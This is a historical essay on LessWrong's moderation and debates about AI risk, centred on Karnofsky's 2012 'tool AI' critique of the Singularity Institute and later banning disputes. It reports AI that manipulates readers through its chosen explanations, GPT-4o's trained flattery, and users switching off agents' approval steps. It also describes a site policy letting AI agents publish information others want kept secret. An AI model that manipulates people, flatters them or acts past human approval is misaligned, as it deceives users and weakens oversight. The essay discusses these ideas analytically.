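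In 2011 he began sending AI researchers a set of questions and publishing their replies on LessWrong. He asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, and how fast a human-level AI might improve itself. Shane Legg of DeepMind put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% and called AI his number one risk for the century. Legg thought the chance of extinction soon afterwards might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

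The research group AI Impacts later counted 37 people in the series. Among those who gave all three dates, the median year for a 50% chance was 2035. Most of the people he interviewed found extinction implausible. The sample included only researchers who chose to answer a stranger's email, so it can't show what the profession believed. But the series did give LessWrong's readers the outside expert opinions that Loosemore had asked for on SL4 in 2006, and most of those experts disagreed with the Institute on the central question.

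### Whether a low score is censorship

Loosemore thought that votes could silence a person as effectively as a moderator could. In the spring of 2012 he complained about his collapsed comments and compared the site to Congress. He asked whether it would be censorship or just a community expressing its view if all the other members shouted whenever one of them stood up to speak. He admitted that this was debatable but said that many people would find it "quite sinister".

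Another member replied that the comparison failed in two ways. Readers could still see a collapsed comment by clicking on it or changing a setting, while nobody can hear a speech through shouting. Congress also makes laws that bind everyone, whereas LessWrong's decisions bound nobody, and people could have the same discussion elsewhere. The member accepted that letting a community choose its topics was in tension with avoiding an echo chamber.

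The reply is right about deletion, but it understates the harm of collapsing comments, since most readers don't open comments that others have marked as worthless. Loosemore's position would also have been worse a few months later, after the developers removed such threads from the recent comments and began deducting karma from people who replied. A group of voters could then make a critic harder to read and penalize anyone who answered him. "Censorship" fits this less well than it fits the deletion of Roko's post, though in both cases fewer people would see the argument.

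### Which criticism lost points

The critical posts from 2010 have scores of 40, 36, 28 and 20, and Holden Karnofsky's much longer criticism of 2012 became one of the highest-scoring posts on the site. LessWrong's readers therefore did not punish criticism of the Institute as such, though these are posts that people still link to, and they probably make the record look kinder than it was. The protester who threatened to increase the risk of human extinction got −75, and a September 2012 post arguing that refining rationality didn't require elitism got −32. The second was an ordinary criticism of the community's attitudes, so avoiding threats did not guarantee a dissenter a fair hearing.

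Critics probably fared worse in comments than in articles, because a handful of hostile voters could make a comment disappear and its author had less room to explain an unfamiliar idea. In 2014 a former professor complained that new members who offered an unpopular interpretation got "karma-bombed out of there", and wanted LessWrong to distinguish garbage from ideas that were merely annoying. Another member replied that refuting a point for the thousand-and-first time becomes dull, even if the newcomer has never heard the refutation.

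Votes could also discourage serious writing without hiding any of it. In 2012 a member listed rough scores for each type of comment he wrote, admitting that he exaggerated slightly. Jokes in the threads about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel earned about 20 karma points, and agreeing with someone popular earned about 10. An important technical correction earned 1, and a badly worded technical point lost him 5. Anyone who wanted karma would learn to avoid difficult subjects, whichever side they were on.

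Another reader thought that LessWrong showed its intolerance mostly by ignoring people. In this reader's view, earlier critics had made some of Karnofsky's points, but they lacked his reputation, so their posts stayed in the less prominent Discussion section and hardly anyone noticed them. This explanation fits the public relations post less well, since that post drew a long and heated debate, and one of the Institute's fellows gave its author hours of attention.

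### One voter who looked like a crowd

A low score is supposed to show what many readers think. In June 2014, after a member asked them to investigate, LessWrong's developers found that a single user, Eugine_Nier, had downvoted more than half of everything that member had written, hundreds of votes in all. Kaj Sotala, who had become a moderator to delete spam, asked the members for guidance and looked into earlier complaints. In July he permanently banned Eugine_Nier, who he said had kept quiet through several public discussions of the problem until someone confronted him with the evidence.

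The cap on downvotes had done little to prevent mass downvoting. A member who earned ten points a month had 120 after a year and could cast 480 downvotes, all against the same person. Other members could not see who had voted, and one said that people had previously doubted whether the mass downvoting was real.

Most commenters welcomed the ban, but a few objected. One pointed out that Sotala was using powers meant for spam to punish someone who had not clearly broken a rule. This commenter thought a large loss of karma would have been enough, but allowed that the ban might still have been right on balance. Sotala also treated users unevenly. He found a second user whose downvotes against one member outnumbered upvotes by 1,625, but gave that user only a warning, explaining that he knew of no other victims and that the downvoted member did not want a ban.

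The Eugine_Nier case makes individual scores from these years less reliable as evidence of what the community thought, even though nothing connects the votes with the argument over AI. A critic whose comments repeatedly scored −1 might have annoyed dozens of readers or only one.

### The charts of decline

A month before the ban, a member had published charts showing that posting in the Discussion section had been falling since about 2011. Some people blamed the voting. Others suggested that members had already said most of what there was to say, or had become more stubborn in their opinions. The charts can't settle this because they only count posts. SL4, which had no voting, had lost its members in much the same way.

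According to the moderators, Eugine_Nier kept coming back under new names and doing the same thing. On 1 December 2016 the site disabled downvotes for everyone, as Vaniver (2016) announced in *Downvotes temporarily disabled*. This might have brought back some of any people who had stayed away for fear of downvotes, but the rebuilt LessWrong opened for testing less than ten months later and changed too many other things for anyone to tell whether it did.

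## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 criticism and the idea of tool AI

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a post on LessWrong advising readers not to give money to the Singularity Institute. He helped to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had concentrated on international aid but kept receiving requests to evaluate the Institute. His post attacked the Institute's theory, staff and bookkeeping, and readers voted it to the top of the site. This episode counts more strongly than any other against the claim that LessWrong suppressed dissent.

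Karnofsky took the danger from AI seriously. He had written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He developed his main alternative to its plans in a published dialogue (GiveWell, 2011) with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. For a long time he stayed out of the technical argument because he thought others were better qualified. He changed his mind after many conversations in which the Institute's supporters failed to give him a clear answer.

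### The case against donating

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong or relied on the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the machine's picture of the world might contain an error that no one noticed until it had begun to change things. Complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and the Institute's plan allowed for no experiments before the final one.

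He also thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant, because nobody knew what advanced AI would be like. Some of the Institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

The rest of his criticism was about the Institute's competence. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky expected unusually rational people to have more achievements, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. The Institute's two most impressive supporters, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, appeared to disagree with its specific views. Its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget,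 and had never explained the theft to his satisfaction.

Supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. He suggested that donors worried about extinction put their money in a fund reserved for preventing it and wait for a better organisation.

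### A planner that reports and does not act

Karnofsky's most original objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the highest-scoring action itself.

Suppose a town asks a planning program how to prevent deaths on a dangerous road. The program uses a fixed set of data and scores each plan by how many deaths it should prevent on that road in a year.

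| Plan | Score | Other predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 2 | Journeys take three minutes longer |
| Build a footbridge | 3 | The town spends $2 million |
| Close the road | 6 | Ambulances take twenty minutes longer to reach the hospital |

An agent would close the road, whereas a tool prints the table, and the council notices that delaying ambulances may kill more people than the road does. The council then tells the program to count all deaths, not only those on the road, and runs it again. Both programs had the same faulty goal, but the tool's users had a chance to correct it.

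Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate scoring possible actions from carrying them out, and that a program that only displayed its results would have no reason to trick anyone. He didn't expect people to use only tools forever. A very capable tool could help them work out how to build a safe agent and let them test its goal beforehand, which might make the Institute's existing theory unnecessary.

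### Whether advice is safer than action

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, allowed that a tool AI might turn out to be the best choice. But he thought building one would take almost the same skills as building a Friendly AI, and that it had dangers of its own.

One difficulty is filling in the last column of the table. Closing a road has countless effects, and a program can't list them all. To pick out the ones worth mentioning, it needs information on what people care about, which is much of the information a Friendly AI would need. In a later exchange with Karnofsky in the comments, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that music is valuable might not mention that loss.

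To give useful advice, the machine may also have to start planning long before it produces any output. Yudkowsky used the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers took about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve any position and that some positions need all twenty. They did this by inventing new mathematics and running new programs. A machine that gave better advice than people on hard problems would have to do this kind of research itself. One commenter added that a system that writes and runs its own experimental programs seems both more effective and more dangerous than one that searches by a fixed method.

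The explanations could also cause harm if the machine chose them for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky replied that a fixed procedure with no goal of its own should do the printing, which would rule out the patient's case. As a more exact example, he described a tool based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The tool would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a huge range of possible programs, so nothing inside it has to correspond to a road or an ambulance, and its plans are only raw output signals.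 Karnofsky said that he couldn't have followed the internal calculations of Google Maps either, but its map made the advice clear. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful comparison. He pointed to the winning entry in a contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like, a blend of 107 algorithms whose predictions were much harder to explain.

Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure avoids the worst of these problems only if people can judge the plan once they see it. A council that can judge a road closure still can't tell from a DNA sequence whether the resulting protein will cure cancer, so it has to trust the machine or run a risky test. Language models have since made explanations easy to get, because they can produce a plain-English justification for almost any answer. But researchers still can't reliably confirm that such an explanation describes the calculation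 that produced the answer.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Other replies were about what people would do with a tool once they had it. Yudkowsky observed that most software already acts without waiting for human approval. Cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post said that in his own work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and he still got surprises.

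Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, argued that people will have reasons to build agents because agents are more powerful than tools. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated something like this, and thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not slow down to apply the Institute's theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them. His answer is a good one for a reckless seventh team, but it doesn't address the systems administrator, who was only trying to save himself work.

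Yudkowsky was less convincing when he defended the Institute for not having discussed tool AI. He listed many people who favoured other solutions, including Goertzel and Hibbard, and said that nobody could reply to every proposal in advance. But Karnofsky had found Shane Legg and another reader discussing what seemed to be a similar idea under one of Yudkowsky's essays. A LessWrong commenter also named two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who thought that tools were the most likely form of AI.

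Muehlhauser agreed with Karnofsky that an attempt to build a Friendly AI might well fail. But he argued that this was a reason to give up only if somebody had a safer plan, so Karnofsky's objection about failure depended on his objection about tool AI. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would all miss the mistake, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. A reader replied that attackers had recently chained fourteen bugs together to break into Google's Chrome browser, which does not even rewrite itself.

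Muehlhauser answered the charge of irrelevance with an argument broader than the dominant framing. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research begun now could improve the odds. This argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. One reader who had been put off by some of Yudkowsky's statements said this part of the reply made them much more inclined to support the Institute.

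### What the Institute admitted and changed

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the criticism. He told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not answered in clear writing. In the comments, he listed what had changed since the Institute hired him in September 2011. Before then, it had no strategic plan or working donor database, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. It now had both, along with monthly progress reports, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts.

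He was unusually frank about how basic these measures were. Many came straight from a beginner's handbook on running charities, and most had cost very little. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Some readers admired this honesty. Another worried that if the Institute had neglected the basics of management, it might also have neglected the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

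Most of these reforms came before the post, so it can't have caused them, though Karnofsky had been making similar complaints to the Institute's representatives since at least 2011. In July Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running it. Two former employees had committed the theft, and the Institute had won judgments requiring them to repay the money. When a reader asked about an independent audit, Muehlhauser said that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that it could have one. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, someone who had been at the board meeting recalled that members had expected donors to punish them for disclosing the theft but had disclosed it anyway.

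The Institute also moved closer to its stated purpose. Muehlhauser explained that it had concentrated on attracting supporters because it lacked the money and people for serious research. A separate organisation took over its rationality training, a change already under way when Karnofsky wrote. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that by October 2013, when Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, MIRI was running mathematical workshops and preparing a list of open problems. Karnofsky wanted to know exactly who was doing what. The Institute largely *absorbed* his criticism of the organisation, since Muehlhauser, its director, accepted it in writing and continued his reforms, but Muehlhauser had already chosen that direction.

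### Money, votes and the welcome

Karnofsky's post had 329 points in 2024 and 323 in July 2026. Yudkowsky's reply has 152 and Muehlhauser's has 71. Soon after the post appeared, one of LessWrong's leading writers said it had more points than anything by Yudkowsky or himself, and that he would now laugh harder than ever when people called the site a cult that suppressed dissent. An editor said he had upvoted it the moment he saw it. Another member, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, called the post excellent and proposed giving each objection its own thread so none would get lost.

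Richard Loosemore, who was complaining in the same discussion about his own treatment, told the Institute's supporters that they welcomed Karnofsky's criticism because they wanted the funds he controlled and would never get them if they suppressed his dissent. A member answered that there was no reason to think even a tenth of the upvotes came from the Institute's staff, and that plenty of people on LessWrong did not support donating to it.

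The member was very probably right about the votes. The Institute's staff was far too small to account for more than 300 points, and anybody protecting its income had good reason to vote against a post that told donors not to give. Loosemore's explanation fits the Institute's official response much better. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply, provided that the director or a majority of the board authorised them, and Muehlhauser marked three pieces as official, totalling 13,940 words. The Institute's leaders may have answered sincerely, and Muehlhauser evidently agreed with much of the criticism, but a critic without influence over donors could not have counted on so much of their time.

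Karnofsky was also welcomed partly because of how he wrote. He praised the staff's sincerity, said what would change his mind, and thanked people who had read a draft, including Alexander Kruel, the sceptic who had surveyed AI researchers. Earlier critics had made some of the same points and received much less attention, so the quality of the arguments can't fully explain his success.

The same thread contains signs that two people felt a quieter kind of pressure, though no moderator had acted against either of them. Yudkowsky had misremembered what happened to Roko's post in 2010, and he withdrew his statement after Wei Dai found Yudkowsky's original announcement of the ban. Another member had remembered the announcement vividly but "chickened out" of mentioning it. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to accept how much more his words could hurt people now that he had status in the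 community. Somebody else had turned down an invitation to become a research associate at the Institute, partly for fear of feeling less free to criticise or support it.

### From AI services to AI agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed an idea like Karnofsky's most fully. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI would grow as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing or checking another system's work. Companies would automate AI research one task at a time, and progress could become extremely fast without any single machine that rewrote itself and pursued its own aims in the world. A service might have to plan, but only for its current task and within fixed limits on time and resources. Drexler could therefore accept Yudkowsky's point that good advice requires planning, which had been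 a problem for a sharp distinction between reporting and acting. He had been writing about automated engineering since the 1980s, so he may have reached the idea independently of Karnofsky.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against such hopes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He wrote that agents would beat tools in business because agents don't have to wait for people. They would also become more intelligent, because a system learns more when it can choose its own data and experiments.

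Karnofsky moved closer to the Institute's opinion of the danger. In January 2014 he met its leaders again to discuss his views. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) shows that he was interested in global catastrophes generally and reluctant to treat extinction risk as a separate category. In 2016 he named the risks of advanced AI as one of three important issues on which he had changed his mind. By 2022 he was arguing, in the essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, that machines no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by their numbers, because the computers used to train the first one could run hundreds of millions of copies. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* thanks him for making the case to sceptics. Muehlhauser had given him a similar argument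 in the 2012 reply, warning that one such AI could become ten billion as fast as people could copy the software.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky led, made MIRI a cautious grant of $500,000 in 2016, even though the reviewers it consulted were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's theoretical papers. It granted $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and recommended a further $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Karnofsky, who had told donors to withhold their money, was now running one of MIRI's largest funders. He had changed his mind about the problem more clearly than about MIRI's way of solving it.

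His forecast that AI would naturally take the form of tools seemed right for a while. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, at first only answered its users. But in March 2023 a program called AutoGPT began feeding a language model's answers back to it as instructions and carrying them out, much as the systems administrator had done with his scripts. By 2026 the leading companies were selling models that work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many can pause for approval before each step, which is roughly Karnofsky's tool mode. Users can often switch this off, and they have an incentive to, because waiting for approval wastes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

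Events have made Karnofsky's forecast obsolete, and they count against his belief that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was only text, but training had favoured it for its effect on the reader, much as Yudkowsky had warned.

Karnofsky also predicted, correctly, that the Institute's early theory would have little influence on how people built advanced AI. He was wrong to think that the question of whether a machine has good goals would probably become unimportant, since AI companies now test their models for bad ones. He also estimated that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably fail. Yudkowsky answered this in 2012 but later became very pessimistic himself. *Practically a Book Review* describes him telling a well-funded field of safety researchers that the problem is harder than they think and that their clever solutions will fail.

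The proposal to deliberately build tools still has defenders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to develop an AI that would explain and predict but not act. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, which sells agents, earlier that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also commented on Karnofsky's draft in 2012.

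## Moderation after LessWrong's relaunch, to 2026

When Karnofsky published his criticism in 2012, Yudkowsky still had a large say in how LessWrong's votes worked. The 2017 relaunch put a paid team in charge. Its head, Oliver Habryka, runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum through Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka (2025) explained in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that members who want a different head moderator can try to persuade Yudkowsky, who kept the power to appoint one, or ask Lightcone's board to replace Habryka as chief executive.

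The team moderates far more than Yudkowsky did, but most of this work is routine. It reads newcomers' submissions, limits how often people can post if their comments score badly, and lets authors control the discussion under their own posts.

### Getting in

In April 2023, just over four months after the release of ChatGPT, many new users were coming to LessWrong to talk about AI and knew little about the site's norms. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, announced that a moderator would have to approve new users' comments before anyone else saw them. He compared a first post to a university application essay. Posts about AI would be held to a higher standard because there were so many of them. So would posts about Roko's basilisk, which in Arnold's experience attracted people looking for something to be anxious about.

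Arnold suggested that anyone whose post on AI had fallen short should read for about sixteen hours, spend four hours thinking about one question they couldn't answer, and then write again. The recommended reading included Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and Paul Christiano's reply to it. Arnold's draft list of common failures included posts calling AI risk a silly worry and posts arguing that alignment was doomed, though he said he didn't strongly disagree with the latter. He told the sceptics that their reaction was reasonable for people who had just heard of the subject, but that they would have to engage with the detailed arguments if they wanted to post.

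These rules don't forbid any opinion, but they are a greater burden on people who think the whole subject is a mistake, because they have the least reason to spend twenty hours studying it. One member asked Arnold to distinguish newcomers who repeat an old objection from those who challenge a basic assumption, and to make clear that the second group was welcome. Arnold's draft answer to the charge of running an echo chamber was that the moderators tried hard not to reject things merely because they disagreed.

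### Rate limits, author bans and two kinds of vote

Approved members can still lose some of their freedom to post if readers vote against them. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the rules as they stood in January 2025. These are four of them:

| Member's position | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | Three comments a day and two posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | One comment a day and one post a fortnight |
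| Last 20 contributions total −1 or lower, with at least three downvoters | One comment an hour, even for established members |
| Last month's contributions total −30 or lower, with at least five downvoters and negative total karma | One comment a week |

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another. Arnold admitted that it didn't work very well. Votes on the new site have different weights, and an experienced member's "strong" vote can count for six points or more. Suppose a member's last twenty comments total +4, and three different people have each downvoted one of them. An opponent among those three can now trigger the limit alone by casting a strong downvote worth six points, which lowers the total to −2. The people who comment most are the most likely to have three downvoters already.

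One member caught by the limits sourly advised others to avoid stating correct facts that readers don't already know, and to use up their daily allowance on comments so dull that nobody would vote on them, which would push their unpopular comments out of the last twenty. He later reported that complaining had earned him enough votes to lift his own limit. Another member said he had waited seven days to join the discussion. Habryka thought few people were affected, but he called a limit that harsh after a single exchange "quite bad" and promised to look at the numbers.

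He still prefers limits to bans. In the 2024 discussion *What's with all the bans recently*, he pointed out that a rate-limited user can complain about the limit in public and answer comments on their own posts. Loosemore could not do either of these things on SL4.

Authors have had their own moderation powers since 2018. Members with 50 karma can ban anyone from commenting on their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 can also do so on their posts that the team has promoted to the front page. An author can therefore block a persistent critic without involving a moderator, even when the critic is right, and the critic then has to reply where fewer of the same readers will see it.

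Readers can now vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and on its quality, and only the quality vote affects karma. If readers use the two votes as intended, this should help with the old problem of telling whether they disliked an argument or its conclusion. The member with the sour advice thought readers didn't use them that way, and that comments that drew heavy disagreement soon lost karma too.

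The Alignment Forum remains closed to non-members, although its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss them. Outsiders usually join by writing about alignment on LessWrong, where they start in the newcomers' queue and users vote on their contributions. After the forum's members have promoted several of these contributions, the administrators may offer membership.

### Text written by machines

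By 2025 the moderators were also trying to work out whether submissions had been written by a person. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) prohibited first-time writers from submitting any text produced by an AI. Established members could use such text if they vouched for every statement and spent at least a minute on every fifty words. The policy also addressed AI agents directly, requiring them to have a human co-author who had put real work into the text. An agent could post alone only if it had information that was not widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This exception applied even if somebody wanted the information kept secret.

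The team replaced most of this in early 2026 but kept the rules for agents. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) describes the old policy as effectively a ban on AI writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against everyone else. Authors must now put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in a labelled block that names the model. Software rejects any post that scores too high on a test for unlabelled AI text, whoever wrote it, and the team lowered the score that triggers a rejection. The team explained that readers want to know what the author believes, and that authors asked to defend a sentence may discover they never believed it.

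Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, objected that several of his most widely read posts would have needed the label, because he dictates drafts and has a model tidy them. Habryka and a colleague answered that those posts were fine and that the detector had passed all of them. Arnold, by contrast, disagreed with his own team because he worried more than Habryka did about what machine-written text would do to the site. He wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that nobody skimming a post could mistake them for the author's words.

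### The ban of Said Achmiz

On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz, a longtime member, for three years. Achmiz had built GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and a separate site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Habryka said this work had earned Achmiz a lot of extra patience.

The thread that Habryka used as a main example was about yeast, and the dispute had nothing to do with AI risk. Benjamin Hoffman had written an essay on how to explain things well, with yeast as his illustration, and claimed that a reader could go on to make hard cider. Achmiz doubted this and produced cider-making instructions that warned that simple methods give poor results.

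Habryka objected to a pattern across hundreds of such exchanges. Achmiz would ask a short question or point to a flaw, the author would reply at length, and Achmiz would find the reply inadequate. If the author asked whether he was accusing them of something, Achmiz would say he was only discussing the subject. Habryka guessed that a good reply takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that rate, ten questions that took Achmiz forty minutes to write would take the author more than three hours to answer. Authors felt they had to answer because readers might take silence for ignorance, and Habryka believed that some stopped posting.

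He also suspected that nearly everyone still voting deep in a long thread was either a moderator or one of a few members with a strong interest in Achmiz, and that the votes therefore gave the author a false picture of what the community thought. He said he had not looked at the voting data and was not confident of this.

To justify a heavy penalty, Habryka borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth G to the offender, and the chance of being caught is p, then a punishment P deters only if

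p × P > G, or in other words P > G / p

If moderators can prove an offence only one time in ten, the punishment must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. Habryka thought veiled aggression was an offence of this kind. But the formula assumes that the offence took place. Veiled aggression is hard to prove largely because sensible readers disagree about whether it is there, which also makes moderators more likely to punish somebody who meant no harm.

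Moderators first warned Achmiz about eight years before they banned him. By Habryka's account, Achmiz replied that he would rather leave than change, but he did neither. He received an official warning in 2018. In April 2023, after a long quarrel between Achmiz and another prominent member, Duncan Sabien, Arnold suspended both of them until they came to terms with the team (Arnold 2023, *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*). Achmiz was then limited to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold noted at the time that Achmiz obeyed any specific rule the team gave him but openly rejected the culture behind it.

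The final dispute began in the summer of 2025, when an author barred Achmiz from his posts. Achmiz objected on his own page, and he and others called the author a coward. Habryka thought Achmiz was again punishing authors for using the tools the site had given them, the behaviour that had led to the 2023 limit.

### His defence

Habryka gave Achmiz two weeks to answer questions in a thread under the announcement. Achmiz began with the announcement's first paragraph, where Habryka wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to comment well. Achmiz said this wording presented a disagreement between two people as one person's failure to grasp the truth. He denied that he had ever called for anyone to censure authors. He pointed out that he had written nearly 6,000 words in the yeast thread, where Habryka accused him of making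 little effort. He added that the moderators themselves had generally started and prolonged the enormous arguments about his conduct.

Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone in a mathematics seminar who keeps asking easily answered questions. Achmiz's most useful suggestion was that readers look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anybody had readily supplied some. The count could have settled part of the dispute, because if people seldom had, his questions were exposing gaps in the posts.

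Achmiz also listed measures short of a ban, such as letting members hide his comments, having different standards in different sections of the site, and setting explicit rules. Explicit rules had the best evidence behind them, since Arnold had found that Achmiz followed them. Habryka replied that his announcement did set out explicit rules. He had drawn them from Achmiz's case, and one of them gives moderators some authority over the tone of comments even when they can't say exactly which words produce it.

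One moderator, who also sits on the board that could dismiss Habryka, discussed the case with Achmiz at length. He said that he had been persuaded to support a ban only this time, and that without him the team would probably have imposed one years earlier. While they talked, Achmiz's comments were getting heavy downvotes. The moderator asked his colleagues about the votes and eventually concluded that they came mainly from the moderators. Moderators were entitled to vote, but Habryka had complained that a few powerful voters distorted the threads Achmiz took part in, and in this case those voters were mostly members of his own team.

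### Whether a smaller remedy would have worked

The longest objection came nine months later from Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz who had written more than a hundred posts for the site. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis (2026) accepted that people who build and maintain a website might be entitled to run it as they see fit. But Habryka had also presented LessWrong as an institution he had inherited on behalf of a whole community, and Davis thought such an institution should have room for critics some members find tiresome. He also asked why it was not enough that authors could already bar Achmiz from their own posts, as eight had done.

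Habryka answered that most authors would never learn they were free to ignore Achmiz, and that those who banned him had to put up with his remarks about it elsewhere. Davis replied that someone banned from a discussion may reasonably say so, and that the site is a proper place to criticise its own features. He went through the comments in question and judged them all reasonable. On the effort that criticism demands, he argued that questions nearly always take less time to write than to answer, whoever asks them, and that readers can downvote the foolish ones.

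Habryka and Davis disagreed most sharply about the evidence. Habryka had written that many top authors gave Achmiz as a leading reason for not posting. Earlier in 2025 he had named some of them, and Davis checked two. The first said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any experience with him. Habryka recalled that Achmiz's name had come up when he and this author talked around 2019, and the author later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. The second had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz became positive once he understood that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka took this as a sign that the second author had been frustrated before then.

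Sabien is a clear case, since he had said publicly that he kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz. Arnold recalled in 2023 that seven well-established members outside the team had complained, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Outsiders cannot check these complaints because they were private. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis found this odd, because complaints from authors are the evidence one would expect if Achmiz was driving them away.

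Some people who disliked Achmiz's comments had asked for less than a ban. One author told the moderators that Achmiz made the site worse for him, but that he did not favour banning people from the whole site for causing discomfort. Another thought that letting authors bar Achmiz was a good solution, and said a year later that he had since liked several of Achmiz's comments. Hoffman, whose yeast thread supplied Habryka's example, called Achmiz annoying and rude but on the whole did not favour the ban either.

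The ban probably did make some authors more comfortable, but it also had a downside. One member had predicted in July 2025 that losing Achmiz would reduce the site's value to him by about 5%. In 2026 he stood by this, and said he also took the ban as a sign that the site was turning against criticism. Most commenters on Davis's essay argued against him, but it finished with 70 points, according to LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, and at least one person who disagreed with it voted it up as a serious attempt at a hard question. Habryka's announcement had 262 points.

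### Still one judge

One LessWrong reader, looking back on Loosemore's 2006 ban from SL4, had objected that Yudkowsky used his power against his main opponent. Habryka was in a similar position. He had argued with Achmiz for years and wrote roughly forty comments against him in one thread over one New Year.

He considered appointing independent judges but decided against it because good ones would be hard to find and expensive, because panels whose members have little at stake tend to do the work badly, and because committees aim for decisions that are easy to defend instead of good ones. He preferred to take personal responsibility, and described the head moderator's traditional power as "unilateral dictatorship". He did adopt some court-like procedures. He promised to let a few days pass between a quarrel and a ban, to encourage colleagues who disagreed to publish their reasons, and to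 let banned people defend themselves on the site.

LessWrong treated Achmiz much better than SL4 treated Loosemore. He had repeated warnings, a decision of about 9,000 words explaining its reasons, a right of reply and a date on which he could return. Members disputed the ban for months, and no one ordered them to stop. But LessWrong has no appeal either, and it has less excuse than SL4 did because it has salaried staff and a board.

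### How dissent about AI is received

Moderators have not been the main obstacle for established writers who attack the site's best-known views on AI. In March 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied point by point to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Pope put the chance at about 5%. His post has 364 points.

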